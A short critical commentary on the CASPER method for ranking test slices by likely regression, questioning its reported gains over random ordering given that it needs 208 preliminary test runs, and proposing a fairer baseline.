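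Muse and colleagues evaluated the ranking by the share of worsened slices a tester would find working down the list, averaged over all possible stopping points. CASPER's relative improvement over a random order ranged from 7.7% to 49.5%. The gains were 8% to 34% with one test per slice and 37% to 46% with four.

The larger gains require running four tests from each of 52 slices. That is 208 runs, or 42% of the full set, before the tester has examined any slice in full. A random order requires no runs, so it is easy to beat. A more informative comparison would rank the slices by the increase in failures on the same sample of tests, which would show whether the behavioural measures improve the ranking.
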